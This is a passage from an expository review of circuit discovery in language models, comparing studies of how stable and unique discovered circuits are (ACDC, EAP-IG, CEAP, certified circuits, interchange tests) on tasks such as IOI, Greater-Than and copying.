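The circuits' KL divergences on IOI are only about 0.00001, which is hard to reconcile with a circuit making a different prediction from the full model on 69% of prompts. The software may have averaged the divergence over the vocabulary instead of summing it. Multiplying by the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary gives about 1.2, which fits the high error much better.

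On Greater-Than, six of the seven circuits had an error of about 0.20, so the low overlaps there look like better evidence that different circuits can work equally well. But the five circuits found with resample ablation again had identical errors, and the fully ablated model might have a similar error. Comparing each circuit with that model would show whether the circuit's edges contribute anything.

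Another experiment changed several settings at once for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than and produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. About half of the 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 in at least 30%, but only a handful in more than 80%. The most common edge, from a late MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5%. This pattern suggests a small stable core, with other edges that vary from circuit to circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the Jaccard index could hide such a core because it counts every edge equally.

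They also corrupted inputs for GPT-2 small by adding Gaussian noise at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits changed with the amplitude and varied most at around 0.2. They regard changing the amplitude as changing the question, because small and large disturbances may affect different components. If so, using more prompts would give a more precise circuit for each amplitude but would not make the circuits for different amplitudes alike.

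### Instability and the proposed minimum

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. Earlier work found non-identifiability in toy models. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because a small sample or a poor approximation can also make circuits vary. For GPT-2 small, the Jaccard indices sometimes formed separate clusters, which could mean that several distinct circuits met the criteria or that a few edges were borderline.

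Using more prompts would help separate these explanations. With 10,000 prompts, the borderline edge in the earlier example would drop out almost every time. If overlap stayed low no matter how large the samples were, sampling noise could not be the reason.

A stable result does not prove that there is only one circuit. When either of two edges is enough to preserve the behavior, ACDC will keep the same one for every sample as long as it tests the edges in the same order.

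Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the variation in circuit error and the average Jaccard index between bootstrap circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if that average is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. In their own bootstrap results, which cover eight combinations of model and task, only the single-edge circuit passes, and the next highest average is 0.69.

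A fixed minimum Jaccard index is also harder for small circuits to meet. If two circuits have $m$ edges each and differ in one, their Jaccard index is $(m-1)/(m+1)$. The index is 0.5 for three edges and 0.94 for 33, and it exceeds 0.8 only with ten or more edges. Reporting how often each edge appears across the resamples would avoid this problem and show which edges are uncertain. Méloux and colleagues propose a similar approach for future work, which is to find a probability distribution over circuits instead of a single circuit.

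They also suggest methods that penalise edges whose scores vary between prompts. This would make circuits more stable, but it could remove an edge that is essential on a tenth of the prompts and unimportant on the rest.

### More accurate scores

Part of the noise comes from the approximations that replace exact ablation, and a better approximation might reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method called CEAP, which changes one step of EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from its corrupted to its clean version in $K$ small steps. Let $a^k$ be an activation after $k$ steps and $g^k$ the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. The two scores are

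$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a^K-a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient, whereas CEAP multiplies the activation's change at each step by the gradient at that step and adds up the results. The scores differ when the activation changes most at a point where the output hardly responds to the activation.

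An example adapted from the paper's proof has two activations that feed separately into the output, and three steps.

| Step | Change in activation 1 | Gradient | Change in activation 2 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Activation 1 actually changes the output by 2/3 and activation 2 changes it by 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores, but EAP-IG gives activation 1 a score of 5/3 × 2/3, or about 1.11, and activation 2 a score of 1, so it ranks them in the wrong order. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times as large, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks such contributions correctly when they simply add up. Real networks also combine contributions in other ways, so the proof applies to them only approximately.

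To test stability, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits, keeping each prompt template separate. They used two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's but were not consistently more faithful.

Wu and colleagues attribute the greater stability to more accurate scores. This is plausible, but the proof concerns accuracy on a single prompt pair, not variation between samples. They also note that a method could get perfect overlap by choosing the same edges for every task, and they rule this out for CEAP by checking that its circuits work.

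CEAP doesn't remove variation due to wording. Wu and colleagues attribute this variation to the model using different circuits for different templates. They cite Méloux and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically, although paraphrasing gave the highest average overlap in that study.

Faithfulness scores can be noisy too. In one test on GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, to rule out averaging over prompts as the problem. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of the faithfulness ratio from 1. For one prompt, it was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 in larger circuits. Such extreme values mostly occurred when the denominator of the ratio, the full model's response to the change of prompt, was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

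They therefore recommend averaging in the order that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit, rather than the order that Miller and colleagues call more natural. Their result also means that a wide spread of scores does not by itself show that a circuit fails on individual prompts.

### Leaving out uncertain components

Another response is to keep the scoring method and include only components that it selects reliably. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete a random part of the dataset, run discovery on the rest and repeat this 1,000 times. The method includes a component if the share of runs that select it is reliably above a confidence level $\tau$, such as 90%, and rules it out if the share that reject it is reliably above the same level. Otherwise the method abstains, and the component stays out. It would abstain on the borderline edge that entered the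 circuit 30% of the time.

The main experiments use image classifiers, with channels as the components. Anani and colleagues also applied the method to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. On ordinary IOI prompts, the certified circuit used 12.9% of the edges and the circuit from EAP-IG alone used 30%, and both gave the right answer every time. On Greater-Than, they used 1% and 4% of the edges.

The method comes with a guarantee against changes to the dataset. If each run deletes every prompt with probability $p$, the guarantee covers up to

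$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or replacements. With $\tau=0.9$ and $p=0.99$, the setting for Greater-Than, $r$ is 50. The dataset had only 100 prompts, so each run used one prompt on average. A high deletion rate makes the guarantee stronger because most runs never see any particular prompt.

It also makes each run noisier. The stronger edge in the earlier example, whose mean and standard deviation are both 0.15, is included in the circuit almost every time with 100 prompts. With five prompts, the average in the IOI experiment, it would be included only about 77% of the time, and the method would abstain.

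Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same after any change within this limit, but they prove something weaker. Suppose just over 90% of runs select an edge and someone replaces 50 prompts. About 39.5% of runs will contain at least one replaced prompt, and in the worst case all of them stop selecting the edge. The share of runs that select it then falls to just over 50%. That is still a majority, as the proof guarantees, but it is below 90%, so repeating the procedure could leave the edge out.

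The reported overlap above 0.95 comes from repeating the procedure on the same images. Anani and colleagues ran it 40 times for each of 100 image classes, with new random deletions each time. The lowest overlap was above 0.95 and the average was 0.973, which shows that 1,000 random deletions are enough for a repeatable result. These figures aren't comparable to the 0.561 from bootstrap resampling, where the dataset itself changed. In a separate test that repeated discovery on different kinds of images, certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap than ordinary ones.

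CEAP reduces errors in the scores, and certification reduces dependence on a few particular prompts, but with either one the circuit still depends on the ablation and metric. Wu and colleagues always replace excluded edges with their values on the corrupted prompt and use differences in logits or probabilities as their main metrics. Certification uses the underlying method's ablation and metric and adds two settings, the deletion rate and the confidence level.

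In the earlier example with components A and B, zero ablation selects only A and resample ablation selects only B. The components' effects don't vary across prompt pairs, so bootstrap resampling would give an overlap of 1 under either ablation, and both circuits would pass certification.

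## The view that many circuits carry out one computation

Two circuits with few edges in common can still carry out the same computation. If a signal can reach the output by several paths, a search that removes every redundant edge will keep one path and discard the others. Which path remains may depend on the prompts, on the ablation or, as in the earlier example of two edges that back each other up, on the order of the tests. People who hold this view therefore ask whether one circuit can replace the other, and don't accept a change in a circuit's boundary as evidence that the model has switched to a different mechanism.

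Makou and colleagues make the most detailed case that many circuits carry out one computation. They gave language models the same task with common words and with rare words, and found circuits that looked specialised for one kind of word but worked almost as well on the other. They call this "phantom specialization".

### Copying common and rare words

Each 21-word prompt in the study consists of five random words, a target word, ten filler words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word, because it followed those five words the first time. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with other random ones, so it no longer contains a repeated sequence.

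The researchers sorted words by how often they occur in The Pile, the Pythia models' training text. They formed four frequency bands of 703 words each, with the same mix of word lengths, and took all the words in a prompt from one band. In a control condition, they sampled words from all four bands in proportion to each word's frequency. For every condition they generated three independent sets of prompts, called draws, and ran ACDC on each. Five models, five conditions and three draws gave 75 circuits.

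The copying rule is the same in every word-frequency band, so there is no obvious reason for a model to use a different mechanism for rare words. The four larger models got at least 92.9% of prompts right in every band. Pythia-70M got only 30% right with the rarest words and 67% with the most common.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

A Jaccard index is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated circuits would score. Suppose two circuits each contain a random fraction $f$ of the model's edges. On average they share a fraction $f^2$ of all edges and together contain $2f-f^2$, so the expected index is about

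$$\frac{f^2}{2f-f^2}=\frac{f}{2-f}.$$

The formula gives about 0.20 for circuits with 32.9% of the edges, as in Pythia-70M, and about 0.013 for circuits with 2.6%, as in Pythia-1.4B. The table shows this value for all five models, along with the circuits' average accuracy on the condition used to find them and on the other four conditions.

| Model | Chance overlap | Overlap between bands | Overlap within a band | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
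|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.20 | 0.763 | 0.795 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.065 | 0.557 | 0.589 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.022 | 0.430 | 0.446 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.049 | 0.465 | 0.478 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.013 | 0.366 | 0.385 | 88% | 86% |

The circuits found in Pythia-1.4B have an agreement index of 0.366, which is 28 times the chance level. Those found in Pythia-70M have an index of 0.763, only about four times chance. Comparing these ratios favours the larger model, because the index can't exceed 1 and the smaller model could have reached at most five times chance. As a share of the range between chance and 1, the increase over chance is 70% for the smaller model and 36% for the larger one. The larger model's circuits vary more, but they still agree much more than expected by chance.

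The formula also gives every edge the same chance of being chosen. Working circuits have to connect the input to the output, so even unrelated ones would probably overlap somewhat more than the formula predicts.

Most of the variation has little to do with word frequency. Two circuits found with different draws of words from the same frequency band overlap only slightly more than two from different bands, by between 0.013 and 0.032. This gap is statistically reliable in every model, so the band does affect which edges ACDC keeps, but drawing new words from the same band changes the circuit almost as much as switching bands does.

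### Running a circuit on another band

The last two columns of the table come from transfer tests, in which circuits lost only one to three percentage points on average when run on other conditions. Circuits found on different draws of prompts from one band were also interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three draws, but across the five models, circuits kept 99% to 102% of their accuracy on prompts from another draw.

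The averages don't show that circuits for rarer words worked better on common words than the reverse. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% right on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands got 71.7% right on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. They repeated the experiment on subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. This fits their explanation, although edges needed only for rare words would also produce the asymmetry on the copying task.

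The edges shared by the circuits from all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. The edges present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in every model above 70M parameters. Edges unique to one condition therefore add almost nothing to performance, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three draws.

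This looser core is better evidence than the transfer efficiency of 81% to 97% described earlier. That figure is supposed to measure the effect of adding one band's unique edges to the core common to all five conditions. But in every model, the rise in accuracy behind it matches the whole gap between the core and the full circuit (0.76 in Pythia-1.4B, for example), and unique edges that add almost nothing could hardly close that gap. The test probably added every edge of the circuit outside the core, including many that also appear in other bands' circuits. If so, it mostly repeats the transfer test on whole circuits.

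Circuits did have a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band. Makou and colleagues consider it a side effect of resample ablation, because it disappeared under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. Neither result is convincing. Under zero ablation, circuits in the three largest models hardly worked, so there was no advantage to measure. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but too variable to be significant. The researchers point out, when they discuss subject–verb agreement, that significance under one ablation and not under another doesn't show that the two disagree.

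Results on the agreement task were otherwise similar. Circuits from different bands differed about as much as circuits from different draws, and edges present in at least three of five conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy. One model, Pythia-410M, had a significant advantage of 1.9 points on its own band.

### Swapping activations between bands

Transfer tests only compare outputs. To compare internal states, Makou and colleagues ran interchange interventions on the full model, so the results don't depend on any choice of circuit. They ran the model on a prompt from one band, replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model now gave the second prompt's target. In the models above 70M, it did at least 94% of the time. The success rate for swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

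These figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By that layer the residual stream probably already contains the answer, so the swap may only show that the model stores its answer in the same form for common and rare words. Two different ways of finding the target would pass this test if they produced the answer in the same form. Swaps in the earliest layers had no effect, so they don't show whether the computation is the same either.

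The models do process rare words differently in one respect, which is that their predictions settle later. When the researchers decoded the residual stream after each layer, the prediction settled 78% to 90% of the way through the model for rare words and 61% to 72% for common ones. They interpret this as a difference in timing within one mechanism, but say its cause is unclear.

### Testing edges and testing their sources

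All these accuracies come from edge-level tests, in which the circuit's edges carry clean activations and all other edges carry corrupted ones. Most studies use a more lenient source-level test, which keeps all of a node's outgoing edges clean if at least one of them is in the circuit. If a head sends its output to 20 later components and the circuit includes one of those edges, the edge-level test keeps that one edge clean, while the source-level test keeps all 20 clean.

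The source-level test therefore includes connections that the circuit leaves out, as the original test of the IOI circuit did. In Pythia-1.4B, the core common to all five conditions got about 12% of prompts right when tested at edge level and about 97% at source level. That is a difference of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 in Pythia-70M.

Source-level tests are also unsuitable for checking whether a difference in edges matters. If two circuits use different edges from the same nodes, the test runs the same enlarged circuit for both, so each will transfer perfectly to the other's prompts even if the selected edges do entirely different things.

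### A model with two known routes

Finding no difference between circuits means little unless the method can detect a difference when there is one. The copying task can't be used to test this, because the Pythia models have no known second mechanism for it. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to produce answers in two ways.

The first token of each prompt is a cue. With one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and answer with the token that followed it. With the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table it memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

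Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers used direct ablation to check whether the rules relied on different components. In six models, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks did the opposite. The researchers then ran the same ACDC procedure on these six.

| | Same route, different draws | Different routes |
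|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Result of the transfer test | 99.9% of accuracy kept | 57.7% of answers right |

Random circuits of the same sizes would have had an index of 0.141 across routes. The 57.7% is also close to the 50% expected from guessing, because the test has only two possible answers, one from each rule.

Pythia-1.4B's bands overlap 28 times as much as random circuits would, while two different routes overlap only about one and a half times as much. The raw overlaps are closer together, at 0.366 for the bands and 0.211 for the routes. The transfer tests separate the two cases even more clearly than the comparison with chance, and they don't require a chance level for overlap.

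The control shows that the procedure can detect two routes that run through different types of component. This is an easy case because the researchers built the task to need two mechanisms and kept only the models that had separated them. In a pretrained model, two mechanisms might use mostly the same heads in slightly different ways. Makou and colleagues estimate that their transfer test has an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and could miss anything smaller.

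Some differences would not show up at any size. ACDC keeps an edge at every token position or at none, so two bands that used the same edge at different positions would appear to use it the same way. ACDC also treats each head as a single unit, so the circuits would be the same even if a head responded to one feature of rare words and a different feature of common ones.

### Backup components

Several circuits can work partly because models compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance both by how much its output directly raises the score of the model's preferred answer and by how much that score falls when they ablate the layer.

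Ablating a layer should change the output by more than the layer's direct effect, because ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the layer's output. For most prompts and layers, it changed the output by less. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 in one example, layer 20 increased its own contribution and partly compensated. They named this the Hydra effect. The Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit similarly compensate when the Name Mover Heads are ablated.

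Suppose a layer contributes 3 to the right answer's score and a later layer contributes 1. If the later layer's contribution rises to 3 when the earlier one is ablated, the total falls only from 4 to 3. A researcher using a threshold of 2 would leave the earlier layer out of the circuit, although it supplied three quarters of the original score. If the search had already removed the later layer, ablating the earlier one would lower the score by the full 3, and the earlier layer would stay in the circuit.

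McGrath and colleagues found that a model compensated for ablated components even though it had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could teach it to keep backups. The compensation was usually partial, so a backup doesn't make the original component irrelevant.

### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

While the experiments with Pythia compare circuits that happened to differ, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for circuits that differ as much as possible. It calls a circuit faithful if its accuracy on the task is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the full model's. Circuits for a task are non-unique if at least two different circuits are faithful, and strongly non-unique if two faithful circuits have a Jaccard index close to zero.

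The researchers give every edge an adjustable score and train the scores so that the surviving edges do the task with all other edges set to zero. The training favors small circuits whose removal from the model breaks the task. After finding one circuit, the researchers search again with an added penalty for each edge reused from it.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289. Both output the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks had indices from 0.051 to 0.110.

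*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes such overlaps as close to chance. Random circuits of these sizes in a graph of 32,491 edges would share about 46 edges and have an index of 0.019, so the IOI circuits overlap about twice as much as random ones. Without the penalty, the circuits found from two different random starting points had an index of 0.185, roughly twelve times chance. Low-overlap circuits exist, but a search that isn't pushed away from earlier results tends to find some of the same edges again.

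The circuits from twenty searches with the penalty had 11 edges in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one circuit. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost never share even one edge. The 11 edges alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them gave it 86.7% of the time. When the researchers prohibited these three, their search no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. The researchers take the small overlap as evidence against a common core, but the results look more like a small core with interchangeable surroundings, as in the Pythia models, than like separate mechanisms.

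The search avoided the three edges when the researchers split the IOI prompts by name order. However, the right answer is then always the first name in one half and the second name in the other, so a circuit could pick it by position alone, without working out which name occurs twice.

The paper also argues that backups can't explain its results, because the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally. The experiments don't establish that they are, because they test each circuit with everything else set to zero, when backups might well take over. Removing the first IOI circuit from the full model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. If the second circuit worked independently in the full model, we would expect it to keep working. Either it depends on some of the 96 edges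 it shares with the first circuit, or it works only when the rest of the model is set to zero.

Makou and colleagues are more cautious. They claim that ACDC is unstable and that several small subgraphs can do the copying task, but they don't think their evidence settles whether the model has separate parallel routes.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* adds a proof that low-overlap circuits should be common. The proof assumes that each component adds a fixed amount to the output, so a circuit's effect is the sum of these amounts. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, some circuits must produce nearly the same output. But the number of distinguishable outputs grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP block, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which allows at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Even if each prompt had only two distinguishable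 outputs, 156 prompts would be enough for every circuit to have its own pattern of outputs. The proof also assumes that the matching circuits agree with the full model, although the counting shows only that they agree with each other.

### Whether equal output means equal computation

A circuit can produce the right output by a method the full model doesn't use. The three-edge IOI circuit is probably an example. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. Wang and colleagues identified this head as one of the two Negative Name Movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no input that determines where it attends, so it should attend equally to every position. "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head should lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with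 the higher score.

Counting names, without S-Inhibition Heads to direct attention or Name Mover Heads to copy the answer, gives the right name on most prompts. But it is a poor description of how GPT-2 small normally does the task.

In very small networks, researchers can check how common such alternatives are. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and found 85 that gave the right answer on every test input. For each of these, they counted the possible interpretations, which are ways to assign every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each.

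In networks trained on a single logic gate, the median number of interpretations grew from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to about 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The final section of this network, with three layers of three neurons and a single output, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These results support the claim that many circuits can reproduce one behaviour, but undermine the claim that those circuits carry out one computation, because some of the interpretations reach the same answer through different intermediate steps. Researchers can't tell which steps the network takes from its behaviour or, in this case, from knowing which neurons belong to the circuit.

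One reply is that XOR is too easy to match. It has only four combinations of inputs, apart from added noise, so a circuit can get all of them right by accident. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four gates. Stricter requirements for circuits had a similar effect in GPT-2 small. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* ran another discovery method on the IOI task from different random starting points. When the circuits only had to favour the right name, the lowest overlap between any two was 0.064. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every token, it was 0.34.

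Another reply is to test the intermediate steps by intervening on them. If a neuron is supposed to compute AND, changing its activation from the value for 0 to the value for 1 should change the output as the proposed algorithm implies. This rules out many, but not all, explanations that merely reproduce the output. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR this way and found 159 places in the same network where one or the other passed perfectly.

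They also discuss the pragmatic answer that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. By that standard, the circuits for common and rare words are interchangeable for predicting what Pythia will copy. Someone who wanted to change how the model handles rare words would need more evidence, because the transfer tests never altered the model's behaviour on one frequency band while preserving it on another.

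Makou and colleagues mainly conclude that a difference in structure is not enough to establish a difference in mechanism. This conclusion survives the objection, because to support it, it is enough that repeated searches on the same task give different circuits that work equally well on each other's prompts. The title of their paper, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, suggests the stronger claim that all those circuits carry out one computation. To support that claim, they would also need to compare the steps before the answer is ready, but their interchange interventions worked best in layers where the answer was probably ready already.

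## The view that different circuits reveal different computations

Some of the variation between circuits may come from real differences in what the model computes. Researchers define the task, and a model may handle its inputs in more than one way. Suppose a model recalls the answers to small additions from memory but works out larger ones step by step. A researcher who averages edge scores over both kinds of sum gets one circuit that contains both methods, even though the model doesn't use a single algorithm for all the prompts. People who hold this view want to know which inputs share a mechanism before they decide which components belong to its circuit.

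In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) criticise existing discovery methods for assuming one mechanism per task. These methods don't check whether the model processes all the prompts in the same way, and because they average edge scores across prompts, they produce one circuit even if the model processes some prompts differently.

### One circuit from two tasks

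To show what averaging can hide, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two tasks that need different circuits, IOI and sequence completion. In sequence completion, the model sees a repeated list of names and has to supply the next one. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small with 600 prompts at a time, kept 5% of the edges (about 1,600), and tested each circuit on the two tasks separately.

| Prompts used for discovery | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on sequence completion |
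|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Sequence completion only | −0.47 | 0.60 |

They also varied the mixture in steps of 10% and divided each circuit's faithfulness on IOI by 0.63, the IOI circuit's score. This relative score was −0.75 when discovery used only sequence prompts and rose to 0.88 when IOI made up 30% of the data. At 40%, the mixed circuit did as well on IOI as the IOI circuit.

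A minority of prompts can be enough to put an edge in the circuit when the cutoff applies to the edge's average score. Suppose an edge scores 1 on every IOI prompt and 0 on every sequence prompt, and the cutoff is 0.25. Its average score equals the share of IOI prompts, so it enters the circuit if they make up 30% of the prompts but not if they make up 20%. A circuit could therefore miss a mechanism that the model uses on a tenth of the prompts, yet contain nearly all of one that it uses on a third.

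High faithfulness on a mixed dataset is therefore weak evidence that the circuit contains only one mechanism. Of the edges in the half-and-half circuit, 27% were in both single-task circuits, 39% only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit kept about two thirds of the IOI circuit's edges and was just as faithful on IOI, so the other third were unnecessary or replaceable. This suggests that the result depends on circuit size, because a circuit of 1,600 edges has room for most of what each task needs, but a much smaller one probably doesn't.

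Exact patching in GPT-2 small gave a similar result, as did EAP-IG in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. EAP was less consistent, with no effect in two of its nine mixtures. One of those two combined addition with entity binding, where the model must recall which object is in which box. The mixed circuit reached 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that discovery can merge two mechanisms without a drop in faithfulness. They mixed the tasks on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary datasets for one task contain such mixtures.

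### Families of prompts

Some evidence for several mechanisms within one task comes from finding a circuit for each prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced single IOI prompts with a method called ACC++, which runs the model once and uses no corrupted prompt or patching. It explains why each attention head attends where it does. A head's attention from position $d$ to position $s$ depends on the score

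$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d\cdot u_k)\,(v_k\cdot x_s),$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream at the two positions. The matrix $\Omega$ comes from the head's weights, and the sum splits it into separate directions, with $u_k$ and $v_k$ as the $k$-th pair of directions and $\sigma_k$ as its strength. Since the residual stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote, the score splits further into one term for each component and direction. Franco and colleagues call what a component writes along one direction a signal. ACC++ removes the most influential signals until the head's attention to that position falls below a threshold. It adds the components that wrote those signals to the circuit, then repeats the process for any of them that are attention heads.

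The method does not require choosing a corrupted prompt, but it still needs a threshold. Removing a signal also amounts to zero-ablating one direction of a component's output.

The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small had 154 edges on average and formed distinct clusters that depended mainly on the order of the two names. In Pythia-160M, the clusters depended on smaller changes in wording. Heads received different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. When they translated the task into other languages, the circuits reused the same components, but the signals were often specific to one language.

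Differences in signals are better evidence about computation than differences in edges, because they concern the information a head responds to. An ordinary circuit doesn't record them, since an edge between two heads is the same edge whatever signal it carries. But the content of many signals is unclear. Franco and colleagues used one language model to describe the signals and another to check the descriptions, and counted 63% of signals as interpretable in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

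Wu and colleagues argue that different templates activate distinct circuits. They used CEAP, their modification of EAP-IG, to find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, all for one task but written in several templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Noise in the scores can't explain this pattern, because it would also have reduced the overlap within groups.

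People can phrase a task in endless ways, so Wu and colleagues suspect that nobody can find a comprehensive circuit for it. They tested whether the sparse models of Gao and colleagues use one circuit for all templates. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did the circuits for different tasks. The sparser models may simply use the same neurons for more purposes.

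Wu and colleagues give one example where the difference affected the model's output. They tried to push the model towards plural verbs on one prompt using a circuit from another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. This shows that a circuit from a different prompt can have the opposite of the intended effect, but one example can't show how often that happens or whether templates are the reason.

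Other work has found more overlap between formats. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task, such as giving a word's antonym, with prompts that only show examples of it. It identified attention heads for each task, which it calls lexical task heads. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt, and the shared heads produced the same outputs for both.

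Whether prompts seem to share a circuit also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, using the top 10% of nodes. It then measured the share of each circuit's nodes that appeared in at least half of the task's circuits. The median share was 88.6% when the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single MLP neurons.

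Neither figure is conclusive, though the first seems to support one circuit per task and the second a circuit for every prompt. Ablating one task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as ablating their own circuits did, so the shared heads and blocks were not specific to a task. The scoring method also affected which circuit was found more than the task did. For the same task, the circuits found by EAP-IG and by another method based on a similar approximation had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

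### A circuit for one prompt

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. Their prompts include multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge.

Scoring such a circuit is difficult, because the denominator of the normalised faithfulness $f$ can be very small on a single prompt. For one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while the circuit scored 0.10, which gives an $f$ of more than 2. Wu and Barez replace $f$ with normalized deviation faithfulness,

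$$\mathrm{NDF}=1-\min\left(\lvert 1-f\rvert,\,1\right),$$

which always lies between 0 and 1 and penalises overshooting as much as falling short. This stops a few extreme prompts from dominating an average. It doesn't remove the small denominator, though. The circuit for the marketing question missed the full model's score by 0.14 and got an NDF of 0. A circuit for another question missed by 1.09 and also got 0.

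Finding the circuit is also harder with one prompt. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits found from single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit of the same size found from averaged scores recovered about 65% on the whole dataset.

Wu and Barez got better results by also finding circuits for nine paraphrases of the prompt, running all ten circuits on the original prompt and keeping the best. On MMLU questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this gave an average NDF of about 0.6 with 1.3% of the edges. A circuit based on scores from the original prompt alone needed about 52% of the edges to do as well. Choosing the best of ten inflates the result somewhat, but selection alone can't explain the 0.6. On astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits reached only about 0.2 until the circuits were more than ten times as large.

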